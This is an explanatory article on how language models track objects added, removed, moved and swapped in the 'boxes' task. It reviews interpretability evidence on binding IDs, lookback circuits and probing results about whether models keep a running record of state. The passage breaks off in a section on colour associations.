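# How language models track objects that are added, removed, moved and swapped

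## The boxes task and the three ways a model could solve it

Entity tracking is the ability to follow how the things described in a text change as the text goes on. For example, a reader uses it to know that the eggs in a recipe are already in the batter. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can track entities to some extent. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside these networks, want to know how. They first worked out how a model names the object in a given box after a few sentences place objects in boxes and nothing changes. It is less clear whether the same explanation holds when objects are then added, removed, moved or swapped.

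Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced the boxes task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, and much of the work on this question uses it or a variant.

### The task

A prompt starts with descriptions, which give the initial contents of the boxes. Operations follow, which change the contents, and the prompt ends in a query, an unfinished sentence about one box (the queried box). A small version with three boxes:

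*The apple is in Box 0, the key is in Box 1, the coin and the lamp are in Box 2. Put the ring into Box 1. Remove the lamp from Box 2. Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the*

| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the descriptions | apple | key | coin, lamp |
| Put the ring into Box 1. | apple | key, ring | coin, lamp |
| Remove the lamp from Box 2. | apple | key, ring | coin |
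| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. | nothing | key, ring, apple | coin |

The model should continue with the key, the ring and the apple, in any order. No single sentence contains this answer. It depends on one description, one put operation and one move operation, and the remove operation doesn't affect it.

Kim and Schuster's own version is larger, with seven boxes, 100 possible objects and at most three objects in a box. A program randomly generates a starting state with about two objects per box, then twelve operations, each possible when it occurs (for example, a lamp can be removed only from a box that contains one). The test includes one question about each box at the start and after each operation, which makes 91 questions per scenario. An answer counts as correct only if it names everything in the box and nothing else.

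The boxes task has no instruction that empties a box outright, because such an instruction would give away the box's final state without any tracking. This problem affected a 2021 experiment by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, which used a similar world of beakers and coloured liquids and reported that about 75% of the beakers' states could be read from a model's internals. Kim and Schuster re-examined the results and found that most of the beakers had either never changed or ended up empty. On the 12.4% of cases that did require tracking, accuracy was 3.1%. Researchers also sort results on the boxes task by how many operations affected the queried box, because a model can copy the description if there were none, as Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) point out in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*. Accuracy generally falls as the number of operations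 grows.

The task's wording varies between studies, which sometimes matters. Kim and Schuster wrote "Box 1 contains the key", which has the same opening words as the query, so a model could find the answer by looking for an earlier match. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reversed the sentence ("the key is in Box 1") to block that shortcut. The original task also has no swaps. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) study prompts in which two boxes exchange their contents. A swap sentence names two boxes and no object, so that sentence alone doesn't show what each box ends up holding.

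### What a transformer can do with earlier text

The models in the interpretability experiments are transformers that produce text from left to right. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta). Each layer computes something from the vector at each token position and adds the result to that vector. The accumulated vector is called the residual stream of that position. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's residual stream to assign a probability to every possible next token.

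Information moves from one position to another only through attention heads, of which each layer has several. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query at the end of a boxes prompt.) The head takes the dot product of the query vector at position *i* with the key vector at position *j*, which gives a large number if the two match well. It then turns these numbers into weights that add up to one and collects the value vectors in proportion. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives the rule in one line:

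$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \text{softmax}_j\!\left(q_i^{\top} k_j\right) v_j$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value vectors, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. The match between query and key vectors therefore determines where a head reads from, and the value vectors determine what it reads.

The condition *j* ≤ *i* is the most important part of the formula for entity tracking. It means that a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, but never on later ones. In "the apple is in Box 0", the vectors at "apple" cannot contain the box number, because the number comes later. Only the vectors at "0" and the tokens after it can link the apple to its box. A token's keys and values also never change once the model has computed them, so software stores them in the KV cache for reuse.

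It follows that a later sentence cannot revise the representation of "the apple is in Box 0". When the model reaches "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1", the old keys and values stay exactly as they were, still tying the apple to Box 0, and every later token can still read them. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, draw the consequence. Whatever the model later has to go on about an update, it either stored on tokens from the operation onwards, or it has to work out when the question arrives. Overwriting the old entry is not an option. (Kim and Schuster also tested T5 models, which have an encoder that attends in both directions, and the argument does not carry over to those.)

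The query comes last, so what the model computes while processing the operations cannot depend on which box the query will ask about. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) suggests, as an intuition rather than a result, that this shapes what models learn to store. A model cannot prepare an answer to every possible question, so it may do better to leave information where it is, next to a kind of address, and retrieve it when needed. This fits the fact that the whole text remains available to the model. Kim and Schuster compare the model to a person who may reread the page after hearing the question, and few people who could do that would memorise the contents of seven boxes.

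### Probes and patching

To find out what a model does, researchers need to look at its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. One tool is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that they train to read a particular fact from the activations while the model stays fixed. Tang and colleagues trained 100 probes, one for each object, to predict which of the seven boxes, if any, holds it. In the example above, the ring's probe should predict Box 1 and the lamp's probe should predict no box. Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given prompt, so a probe that always predicts "absent" scores well. Tang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on just the objects that the text mentions.

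A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) makes this distinction. For example, the apple's new location might be in a vector that no later head reads. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since it could be at another token or in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick up.

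Activation patching tests for use. Researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one detail, say a sock in Box S in one and a cup in the other. They then run the cup text again, but overwrite the activations at one token and one layer with those from the sock run. If the answer shifts from cup to sock, the activations at that spot affect the answer. Li and colleagues put the size of the shift on a scale:

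$$\text{NLD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{cup}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{sock}} - \text{LD}_{\text{cup}}}$$

LD is the log-probability of "sock" minus that of "cup" in a given run. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the "sock" answer.

Patching has the opposite weakness to probing, since it can show that a location matters without showing what information is there. Choosing the texts carefully helps. Prakash and colleagues patched between two stories, each with two drinks, where the second story had different drinks and introduced the characters in reverse order. If the copied vector holds the name of a drink, the model should answer with a drink from the second story. If it holds only the drink's place in the order, the model should answer with the drink in that place in the first story, which is the wrong answer for both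 stories.

Path patching is more selective still. It changes only what one component passes to another, such as from one attention head to a later one. Oh and Demberg patch the input to a head's query vector to test whether the earlier head affects where the later one attends, and the input to its value vectors to test whether the later head reads information that the earlier head wrote. They keep the heads that lower the probability of the correct answer most when patched, then look for the heads that feed into those, and repeat this backwards through the network. The result is a circuit, a small set of connected heads that accounts for most of the behaviour.

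### Three candidate solutions

A model could keep a running record of what is in every box and update it at each operation. In the example, the activations at the end of the move sentence would then contain the whole last row of the table, including the coin in Box 2, which the move does not touch. Probes there should find every object's location. Patching in the record from a different story should change the answer about any box whose contents differ between the stories, and the model should rarely have to return to the descriptions. Any question then takes a single lookup, but the record has to hold up to 21 objects in the full task, and each update depends on the one before. A head can read only what lower layers have produced, so if the model applies operations one at a time, each further operation takes another layer. Li and colleagues work out what probes should find if a model tracks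 a series of reorderings this way. With *T* steps, a probe at layer *l* should find the correct state at a fraction *l*/*T* of the positions. A model that combined neighbouring operations before applying them would need far fewer layers.

In rebinding at the operation, the model records only what the operation changes. While processing "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1", it writes a new association between the apple and Box 1 on the tokens of that sentence, and later queries use that association directly. It writes nothing about the coin. Probes on the operation's tokens should therefore find the new contents of the boxes involved but fail on the other boxes, and patching those tokens should change only the answers about the boxes involved. The old association remains in the KV cache, so the model also needs a way to select the new one.

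The third way is query-time computation, in which the model works out what is in the queried box only once the query appears. The operation's tokens hold little more than the content of their own sentence. Probes at the last token should find the contents of the queried box but not of the others, and patching near the end of the prompt should have more effect than patching the operation. The model could combine the sentences by applying the operations one after another in successive layers, in which case probes should find the box's earlier contents in lower layers and its final contents in higher ones. It could also gather everything in parallel, in which case no such order should appear.

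Some operations separate these candidates better than others. The sentence "Put the ring into Box 1" already names the ring, so finding the ring represented on its tokens is little evidence that the model has updated anything. Swaps are more useful because a swap sentence doesn't name the objects. If an object's name is represented on its tokens, the model must have carried it there from an earlier sentence. Oh and Demberg test two competing accounts of how models handle swaps. In "global state update", the model keeps a running record. "Retrieval conditioned rebinding" is, despite the name, largely a form of query-time computation. The descriptions keep their original associations, and when asked about one of the swapped boxes, the model looks up what the other one held at the start.

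A model might combine these methods, and there is no strong reason to expect it to use only one. It might treat a put differently from a remove, or store a partial result at the operation, such as a pointer to the right description, and work out the answer at the query. Different models may also use different methods. Li and colleagues trained transformers on reorderings and found that they learned one of two mechanisms, and that chance played a large part in which one. A model might also store more at the operation than it later uses, so Wu and Shomali study what the model stores there separately from what it reads back.

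## How models answer when nothing has moved

Without operations, the boxes task is a lookup. One clause puts the key in Box 1, the query mentions Box 1, and the model has to answer "key". Between 2023 and 2025, researchers worked out much of how models do this, using texts in which each object's location was given once and never changed. Most explanations of how models handle operations start from these results.

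### Binding IDs

Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and is then asked which city Bob lives in. It can't have learned to link Bob to Thailand in training, so it must represent that link in its activations. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same internal marker, which they call a binding ID, and answers by finding the country whose ID matches Bob's.

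In their account the ID is a vector that the model adds to the representation of each member. For a box and an object that form pair number *k*, this gives

$$r(\text{Box 1}) = f(\text{Box 1}) + u_k \qquad\qquad r(\text{key}) = g(\text{key}) + v_k$$

The first term on each side is the identity of the box or object, and the second is the ID. The vectors *u* and *v* need not be equal, as long as the model can match each *u* to its *v*.

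If this is right, swapping the IDs of two countries should swap the answers, even though the countries' names stay where they are. Feng and Steinhardt could not observe an ID directly, but they could estimate the difference between two IDs. They subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples to cancel out the countries' identities. They then added this difference at the first country, subtracted it at the second, and did the same for the people. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, measured against the original text.

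| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing because the model gives the right answers again after two exchanges, even though two disturb the activations more than one does. After the second exchange, each person has the same ID as the right country. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

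The IDs also carry over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt estimated them on questions about coloured shapes, inserted them into texts about people and countries, and got 71% accuracy with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%. They found that the model confuses pairs whose IDs lie close together, which could be a problem in texts with more pairs. On a multiple-choice task, however, one model stored the letter and text of each option together on the option's last tokens, without a shared ID.

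Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found the same mechanism in small networks they trained from scratch on two-pair texts. Exchanging the IDs changed the answer up to 100% of the time, but 23% of the time when the vocabulary had only five tokens, so a network seems to need varied training data before it learns to use IDs.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) summarises a 2024 account of what an ID contains. Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui found that a small part of the activations encodes the order of mention, and that changing that part ties an entity to a different attribute. Some papers therefore use the term "ordering IDs". Order is a convenient marker because the model can't use later tokens when it processes a token. In "the key is in Box 1", the model can mark "key" as the second object before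 it reaches the box, and then mark "1" as the second box, so that the two tokens match.

Feng and Steinhardt also found that position makes little difference. The models they studied use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates query and key vectors so that their match depends on how far apart two tokens are. By altering the rotation, Feng and Steinhardt made two people appear to have changed places in the text, and the model still paired each person with the same country. This is compatible with the result above because altering the rotation doesn't change the ID. Once the model has encoded "second" in a token's activations, the token keeps that marker even if its apparent position changes.

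### From the query to the key

Binding IDs explain what the model stores. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied the attention heads that use this stored information. They gave Llama-7B, another early Meta model, descriptions of seven boxes, each labelled with a letter and containing one object, with no operations. The model answered 66% of the queries correctly, compared with 14% for guessing. Using path patching and some pruning, they identified a circuit of 72 heads in four groups, named A to D from the output backwards. With every other head fixed at its average output, the circuit still reached 66%, while random sets of 72 heads scored zero.

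Here is how the circuit would handle a short text: *The apple is in Box 0, the key is in Box 1, the coin is in Box 2. Box 1 contains the*

1. Group D (5 heads, layers 8 to 12) is active at the "1" in the description. Its heads attend to their own clause, "the key is in Box 1", and add what they collect to the residual stream at "1".
2. Group C (20 heads, layers 1 to 13) is active at the "1" in the query. Its heads attend to the earlier "1" and bring over the position of that clause, which is second.
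3. Group B (7 heads, layers 11 to 19) is active at the last token, "the". Its heads attend to the "1" in the query and copy the position from there.
4. Group A (40 heads, layers 14 to 29) is active at the last token too. The position enters these heads' query vectors, so they attend to the second object, "key". They copy its name, and the model outputs "key".

The word "key" stays on its own token until the last step, and before then the heads pass along only its position. Prakash and colleagues checked this by patching between two texts. The first listed a document, a pot and a cross, and its query was about the first box. The second listed a book, a cup and a computer, and its query was about the third. When a head is copied from the second text into the first, the answer should shift towards "computer" if the head carries the object's name, or towards "cross", the third object in the first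 text, if it carries the position. By this test, 5 of the 7 heads in group B and 14 of the 20 in group C carried position, while all 40 in group A carried the object.

The first step is the least certain. The researchers could not establish what the heads in group D pass on, and named them "structure readers" only because of where they attend. Removing the whole group from the full model lowered its accuracy just from 66% to 58%. The circuit is also incomplete, since the model still answered 19% of queries correctly without group A. Other heads can evidently fetch the object when that group is missing.

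It is also unclear exactly what the model counts. Prakash and colleagues changed the wording of the second text and measured how often the copied position still led to the expected object. Adding irrelevant text at the start made little difference, with success at about 35%. Success fell to 20% when three extra boxes were mentioned before the relevant clause, and to 18% when "is in" was changed to "is not in". They suspect that the model numbers the associations between boxes and objects from the start of the text and also tracks what kind of association each one is. This matters for operations because every operation mentions at least one box again. Tests on descriptions alone can't show whether "Put the ring into Box 1" gets the next number or disturbs the numbering.

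The example works partly because "1" occurs only once before the query, so group C has only one occurrence to find. After "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1", there would be two occurrences, and nothing in the circuit described so far determines whether the model uses the first, the second or both.

The circuit generalises across models. It recovered 88% to 97% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Two of these had trained on arithmetic and reached 82% on the task. Tang and colleagues found four groups with the same roles in CodeLlama-13B, and a similar circuit for objects that a put operation adds.

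### Pointers, addresses and payloads

In 2025 Prakash and colleagues described the general pattern behind these steps, the lookback, in terms borrowed from computer memory. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as an order of mention, to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token that also holds the payload, the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query vector, which matches the key vector made from the address, and the head copies the payload to the later token. The two copies do not have to be identical, as long as their dot product is high after the head transforms them.

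In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what one character believes a certain container holds. The model answers with two lookbacks. In the first, the binding lookback, the pointer consists of the binding IDs of the character and the container in the question. The matching address is at the token of the right drink, and the payload is that drink's ID, for example "second drink". This payload then serves as the pointer for the answer lookback, which retrieves the drink's name.

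The model handles the box example in the same two stages, going from "Box 1" to "second" and then from "second" to "key". The storage differs slightly. In the stories, the drink comes last in its clause, so its token can hold the IDs of the character and the container. In the box example, the token "1" has that role instead of the object's token.

Patching shows at which layers Llama-3-70B replaces a drink's ID with its name. When the researchers copied the last token's vector from the story with the reversed order, at any layer from 34 to 52, the model named the other drink in the original story, because the vector carried an ID that the model then used to look up the drink. When they copied it beyond layer 56, the model named the drink from the reversed story in all 80 cases. The answer lookback therefore replaces the ID with the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56. The earlier stages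 come in the expected order: the IDs of characters and containers have their effect at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34, and at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38. The study also reports the mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

The characters in the study fill each container once, and nobody empties or swaps the containers afterwards. Although the study describes the characters as changing the containers' state, a sentence about filling a cup only describes what the cup holds, and the model never has to choose between an old drink and a new one.

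*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the matching itself. It compares query and key vectors that agree on one feature with vectors that disagree on it, holding other features constant. The difference isolates the directions through which that feature draws attention. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, the method finds small sets of such directions for binding, as one would expect if pointers and addresses are real parts of the computation.

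### Position is one signal among three

Most of this evidence comes from texts with two or three pairs, where nearly every pair is at the start or the end. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used texts with up to twenty pairs or triples and found that order of mention was no longer enough. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and distinguished three signals that the last token can carry.

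With the positional signal, the one described so far, the model fetches whatever is in the second pair. With the lexical signal, it uses the content of the query instead and fetches whatever goes with Box 1. The reflexive signal points directly at the answer's own token. It is useful when the object comes before the box, as in "the key is in Box 1". Here "key" can't carry the box as an address, because the box comes later, but the "1" can carry a pointer back to "key". When the query mentions Box 1, the model follows that pointer.

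To separate the signals, the researchers patched the last token between two texts that made each signal lead to a different answer. A small version, in which the question asks for the box:

| | Pairs, in order | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | apple 0, key 1, coin 2, ring 3 | Where is the ring? | Box 3 |
| Second text | apple 2, coin 1, key 0, ring 3 | Where is the key? | Box 0 |

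Suppose the last token's vector from the second text replaces the one in the first. If the vector carries a position, it refers to the third pair, which contains the coin in the first text, so the model answers Box 2. If it carries a lexical signal, it refers to the key, and the model answers Box 1. If it carries a reflexive signal, the model answers Box 0, the box the signal pointed to in the second text. If the patch has no effect, the model still answers Box 3.

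The Box 0 result is ambiguous because the copied vector might contain the finished answer rather than a pointer to it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with an answer that did not occur in the receiving text. Copying the vector at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model give that answer, because the pointer had nothing to point to. Copying it one layer later did, because the vector then contained the word itself.

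With twenty groups, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from groups close to the one it indicated, so the signal was still present but less precise. The reflexive and lexical signals are sharper and make up for this. The reflexive signal helps most when the answer comes first in its clause, and the lexical signal helps most when it comes last. A model that reads "the key is in Box 1" and has to complete "Box 1 contains the" should therefore rely mostly on the reflexive signal.

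Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a simple formula for the score of the candidate in group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P,\, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The indices *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. The first term is a bell curve around *i_P*, whose width σ is larger in the middle of the list. The other two terms each favour a single group, and the weights *w* come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.95 on average. A version that assigned all the probability to the positional group scored 0.44, worse than assigning every group the same probability (0.50). This comparison somewhat understates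 the positional signal, since a bell curve without the other two signals still scored 0.69 to 0.84. However, none of the partial versions matched the full formula for every place that the answer can take in its clause.

If a model treats each operation as another group, the longest prompts in the original boxes task contain about nineteen groups, close to the number at which the positional signal becomes imprecise.

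The mix also appears to depend on the model's design. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching test on 22 models and 29 binding tasks. Position had the largest share of the three signals in all 13 models that apply RoPE the same way at every layer, but in none of the nine newer models that vary RoPE between layers or leave it out of some. Its share of the answers that one of the signals explained ranged from 22% in a small Gemma 4 model to 65% in Qwen2.5-72B. Even in the 13 models where it led, position often had no majority. Its share in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was about 37%.

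These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models trained with the same settings. Limiting half of the layers to a short stretch of recent text did not reduce the role of position. Removing RoPE from the remaining layers, which see the whole text, cut the ratio of positional to other answers by about half. Their probes suggest this is because such a model represents position less clearly, so it has less information for working out the order in which things were mentioned.

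The strongest models may also use more than these signals. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that one token can hold facts about the current entity and the previous one in nearly separate directions. Models below the frontier made limited use of the facts about the previous entity and struggled on a task that seems to require several bindings on one token. Newer frontier models could do the task, perhaps with a more elaborate form of binding.

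Most of what researchers know about operations comes from older and smaller models. Tang and colleagues used several model families, and two of them, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, are in the group where position has the largest share. So a mechanism for put or move that relies on order of mention in those models may work differently in Gemma 4.

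## Whether models keep a running record of every box

If a model keeps a running record, its activations should contain the location of every object once it has read the last operation, whichever box the query asks about. Correct answers alone can't show that it does. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave people and models short stories in which up to four objects move between four places. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to perfect at every level of complexity, while people's accuracy on open questions fell from 87% to 65%. The models could have kept an up-to-date record or worked out each answer from the story only when the question arrived.

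Early evidence from models' activations suggested that they keep a running record. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, ran the beaker experiment whose probe results Kim and Schuster later traced mostly to easy cases. They also tested whether the models use the information the probes read. They took two texts, each describing a different beaker being drained, and combined parts of their activations so that both beakers should seem empty. With the combined activations, about 75% of the instructions T5 generated were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 29% to 38% with the original activations. So T5 did use an updated state, though only of the simplest kind, since the instruction emptied the beaker completely. T5's encoder also attends in both directions, so the tokens that first described a beaker could reflect what happened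 to it later.

Tang and colleagues looked for a running record in two models that process text only from left to right. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, a Llama 2 model that Meta trained further on code, and repeated the tests on Llama-3.1-70B.

### Global, local and mention probes

The 100 probes from the first section, which predict where each object is, are called global probes. Tang and colleagues trained two more sets of 100 for comparison, local probes and mention probes. All 300 are linear and take as input the residual stream at "the", the last token of the prompt. A global probe predicts which of the seven boxes its object is in, or "no box". A local probe predicts only whether its object is in the queried box. A mention probe predicts whether its object has appeared in the text at all, which tests whether the last token holds any general information about the text.

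In the small example from the first section, the query is about Box 1, which ends up with the apple, the key and the ring. The coin is still in Box 2, and the lamp is gone. The probes should give these outputs:

| Object | Global probe | Local probe | Mention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, key, ring | Box 1 | yes | yes |
| coin | Box 2 | no | yes |
| lamp | no box | no | yes |
| the other 95 objects | no box | no | no |

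The global probes should succeed if a running record reaches the last token, but only the local probes should succeed if the model computes the answer at query time.

The accuracies here cover only the objects mentioned in the text, because at least 79 of the 100 objects are in no box. CodeLlama's global probes stayed below 0.3 at every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, and the mention probes also did well. The last token evidently contains information about which objects occurred, but the probes could not recover which box each object was in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

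The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 exaggerates the difference, because a yes-or-no question is easier than one with eight answers. Even when only mentioned objects are counted, a probe that always outputs "no" would score around 86%, since with seven boxes only about one mentioned object in seven is in the queried box. Tang and colleagues point out this weakness in an appendix and also report recall and precision. The local probes at "the" found 63% of the objects in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they reported were actually there (precision). These results are much less impressive than 0.9, but still far better than chance.

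The local probes' success is also less surprising than it sounds. The probes do best near the final layers, where the residual stream at "the" is about to determine the next word, which should be an object from the queried box. A probe there is close to reading the model's answer. The result shows that the model has worked out something about the queried box by then, but not how or when.

Although the global probes failed, the model could still keep a record of every box at an earlier token. By the time the model reaches "the", the query has already identified the relevant box, so the contents of the other six are no longer needed. The period at the end of the last operation would be a fairer place to look, because it comes before the query. Tang and colleagues tried that period and the other tokens of the query, but they report only that "the" gave the best results.

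The probes used prompts without worked examples, which may not show how well the models can track the boxes. When one operation had affected the queried box, Llama-3.1-70B answered just 29% of queries correctly without worked examples and 91% with two. Part of the difference is an artefact, since a prompt that ends in "contains the" makes it awkward to answer "nothing" about an empty box. Even so, the model might keep better track of the boxes when it is given worked examples, and Tang and colleagues suspect from other tests that such examples change the mechanism in some models.

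### Probes on the operations

A record could be spread across the text, with the tokens of each operation holding the new contents of the boxes it mentions. The latest mention of a box would then always be up to date. Rebinding at the operation predicts the same thing, so this test is relevant to both accounts.

Tang and colleagues trained another 100 yes-or-no probes on the box tokens inside the operations. In their prompts the object always comes before the box, so by the box number the model has read which object the sentence is about. In the example, the probes should find:

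- the key and the ring at "1" in "Put the ring into Box 1";
- the coin at "2" in "Remove the lamp from Box 2";
- nothing at "0" in "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1";
- the key, the ring and the apple at the "1" that ends the same sentence.

The table compares these probes with local probes in the query.

| Model | Token | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
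| CodeLlama-13B | box token in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | box token in an operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B | box token in the query | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | "the" at the end of the query | 89% | 63% | 57% |

For CodeLlama, accuracy is almost the same at an operation and at the end of the query, and the difference shows only in the other two columns. At an operation, only 13% of the objects that the probes placed in a box were there. This precision was even lower at the box token in the query, but rose to 57% two words later, at "the". Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the contents of the queried box only once it has the query.

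These probes read only the last layer, though, which is a serious limitation. Tang and colleagues chose it because the probes at "the" had done best around the final layers. That makes sense at "the", where the model is about to name an object, but at the end of a put operation it is about to predict a period. The last layer's output there only helps with that prediction and isn't available to later tokens, because attention heads draw on the layers below. A record that the model could use to answer the query would have to be in those lower layers, and it might have faded from the residual stream by the end. Some information does seem to get lost this way. "Put the ring into Box 1" itself names one of the objects in the box, and other probes that Tang and colleagues trained could read such pairings accurately at the box token, most clearly around layers 5 to 10.

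Those other probes provide a second test. Each of the 700 covers one combination of a box and an object, and distinguishes between an object that was never in the box, one that is there now and one that has been removed. They did well when they only had to read what the current sentence says about its own box and object. Tang and colleagues then trained a new set to read the state of every pair mentioned so far, as a running record would require. Across those pairs, CodeLlama's probes were correct about a third of the time, no better than guessing among three options.

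This is stronger evidence against a record than the last-layer result, but it is also confounded. The new probes also became worse at reading the pair in the current sentence, which the earlier probes could read at the same token. So at least some of the failure must come from how the probes learned, not from what the model stores.

### Whether layers apply the operations in order

Even without a running record, a model could apply the operations one after another across its layers once the query appears. In the example, Box 1 first contains the key, then the key and the ring, and finally the key, the ring and the apple.

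To test this, Tang and colleagues trained a separate set of yes-or-no probes for each state of the queried box, again layer by layer, and counted only prompts that the model had answered correctly. They compared the results with two predicted patterns:

- If the model works in sequence, the probes for the oldest state should reach their best accuracy in the lowest layers, and the probes for each later state should peak higher up.
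- If the model works in parallel, the probes for all states should improve around the same layers, and those for older states should be less accurate.

In the parallel case, the probes can recover older states because the states overlap. A probe for the state before the move could decode the final contents and be wrong only about the apple.

The results resembled the parallel pattern in both models. The probes for older states had no consistent advantage in lower layers, no matter how many operations had affected the queried box. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information from the whole text at once.

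This is good evidence against the simplest sequential process, in which the names of the objects in each successive state appear at "the" one layer after another. It is weaker evidence against other kinds. In the lookup described in the previous section, the last token carries an object's position, such as "second", through the middle layers, and the name replaces it only late. A model could apply every operation to such positions and look up the names at the end. Probes trained on names would then find nothing until the lookup, when all the states would seem to appear together. A model could also combine the operations before applying them to the initial contents, as some small transformers trained on permutations do, in which case the intermediate contents would never appear.

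### What linear probes can miss, and what they can find

The same reasoning applies to the global probes. Suppose the last token held a record of the form "Box 1: the second and fifth objects mentioned". The model could answer a query about Box 1 by using this record to look up the objects' names earlier in the prompt. But a single linear classifier trained to find the apple couldn't locate it from the record alone, because a list of positions doesn't include the fact that the apple was mentioned second in this particular prompt.

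Format also matters in work on grammar. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Tang and colleagues used only linear probes, so their results count most strongly against a record that lists objects by name and by box in a form a linear classifier can read. Wu and Shomali also recover some values from operation tokens with a specially trained reader, although the original model barely uses them.

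A model does not necessarily use all the information a probe can find. *Slot Machines* gives a clear example, in which one token carried facts about both the current and the previous entity. When Qwen3-32B read descriptions of eight characters, the first character's trait also remained readable deep into the text, so a single token held a sort of partial record.

The model made little use of it for ordinary questions. In another experiment, a text listed characters such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", and the model had to determine whether anyone was tall. When the researchers copied in activations from a text where Alice was tall, the answer changed if they patched Alice's tokens but hardly changed if they patched Bob's, which also carry information about the previous character. The information on Bob's tokens did matter when the question was who came after Alice. If a future study finds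 the contents of all seven boxes on a single token, it will need a similar test to show whether the model uses that information to answer.

Oh and Demberg's patching experiments on Gemma and Llama models provide some causal evidence about swaps. They suggest that these models don't answer from a fully updated record after a swap either.

### Why a model might not need a record

Tang and colleagues suspect that their prompts don't require a model to keep much of a record, because the operations name the objects they affect. For the query about Box 1, the model can find the key in the description, the ring in the put operation and the apple in the move, without tracking what was already in the box at each step. In the permutation tasks used to train small transformers, however, an operation rearranges positions without naming what is in them.

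Tang and colleagues offered this explanation after the fact and did not test it by changing how the operations refer to objects. It also can't be the full explanation if Oh and Demberg are right, since a swap sentence doesn't name any objects. Tang and colleagues mention another reason, which is that pretraining may not encourage a model to learn information that isn't directly relevant to the task. Most of the boxes never come up in the query, so updating each of them would usually be wasted.

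Models trained on sequences of Othello moves do develop internal representations of the board, as Drożdż and Heilbron note in their review of earlier work. An Othello move names one square but can flip pieces on many others. The model also has to predict a legal move after every move, and whether a move is legal may depend on any part of the board. Both conditions favour keeping a running record. The boxes task has neither, because its operations usually state what changes and its only query comes at the end. It would be informative to probe the same language model on texts that ask about a different box after every operation.

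### Colours that stay the same

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* provides independent evidence that models reread associations from their source. Its texts give an object one colour in reality and another in a painting. One experiment uses two objects, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in the painting, and a bowl that is red in reality and brown in the painting. The text then mentions one of them again, as in "Consider the cup". If the model had kept the colours attached to the cup, a probe at this later mention should read the cup's colours much better than the bowl's.

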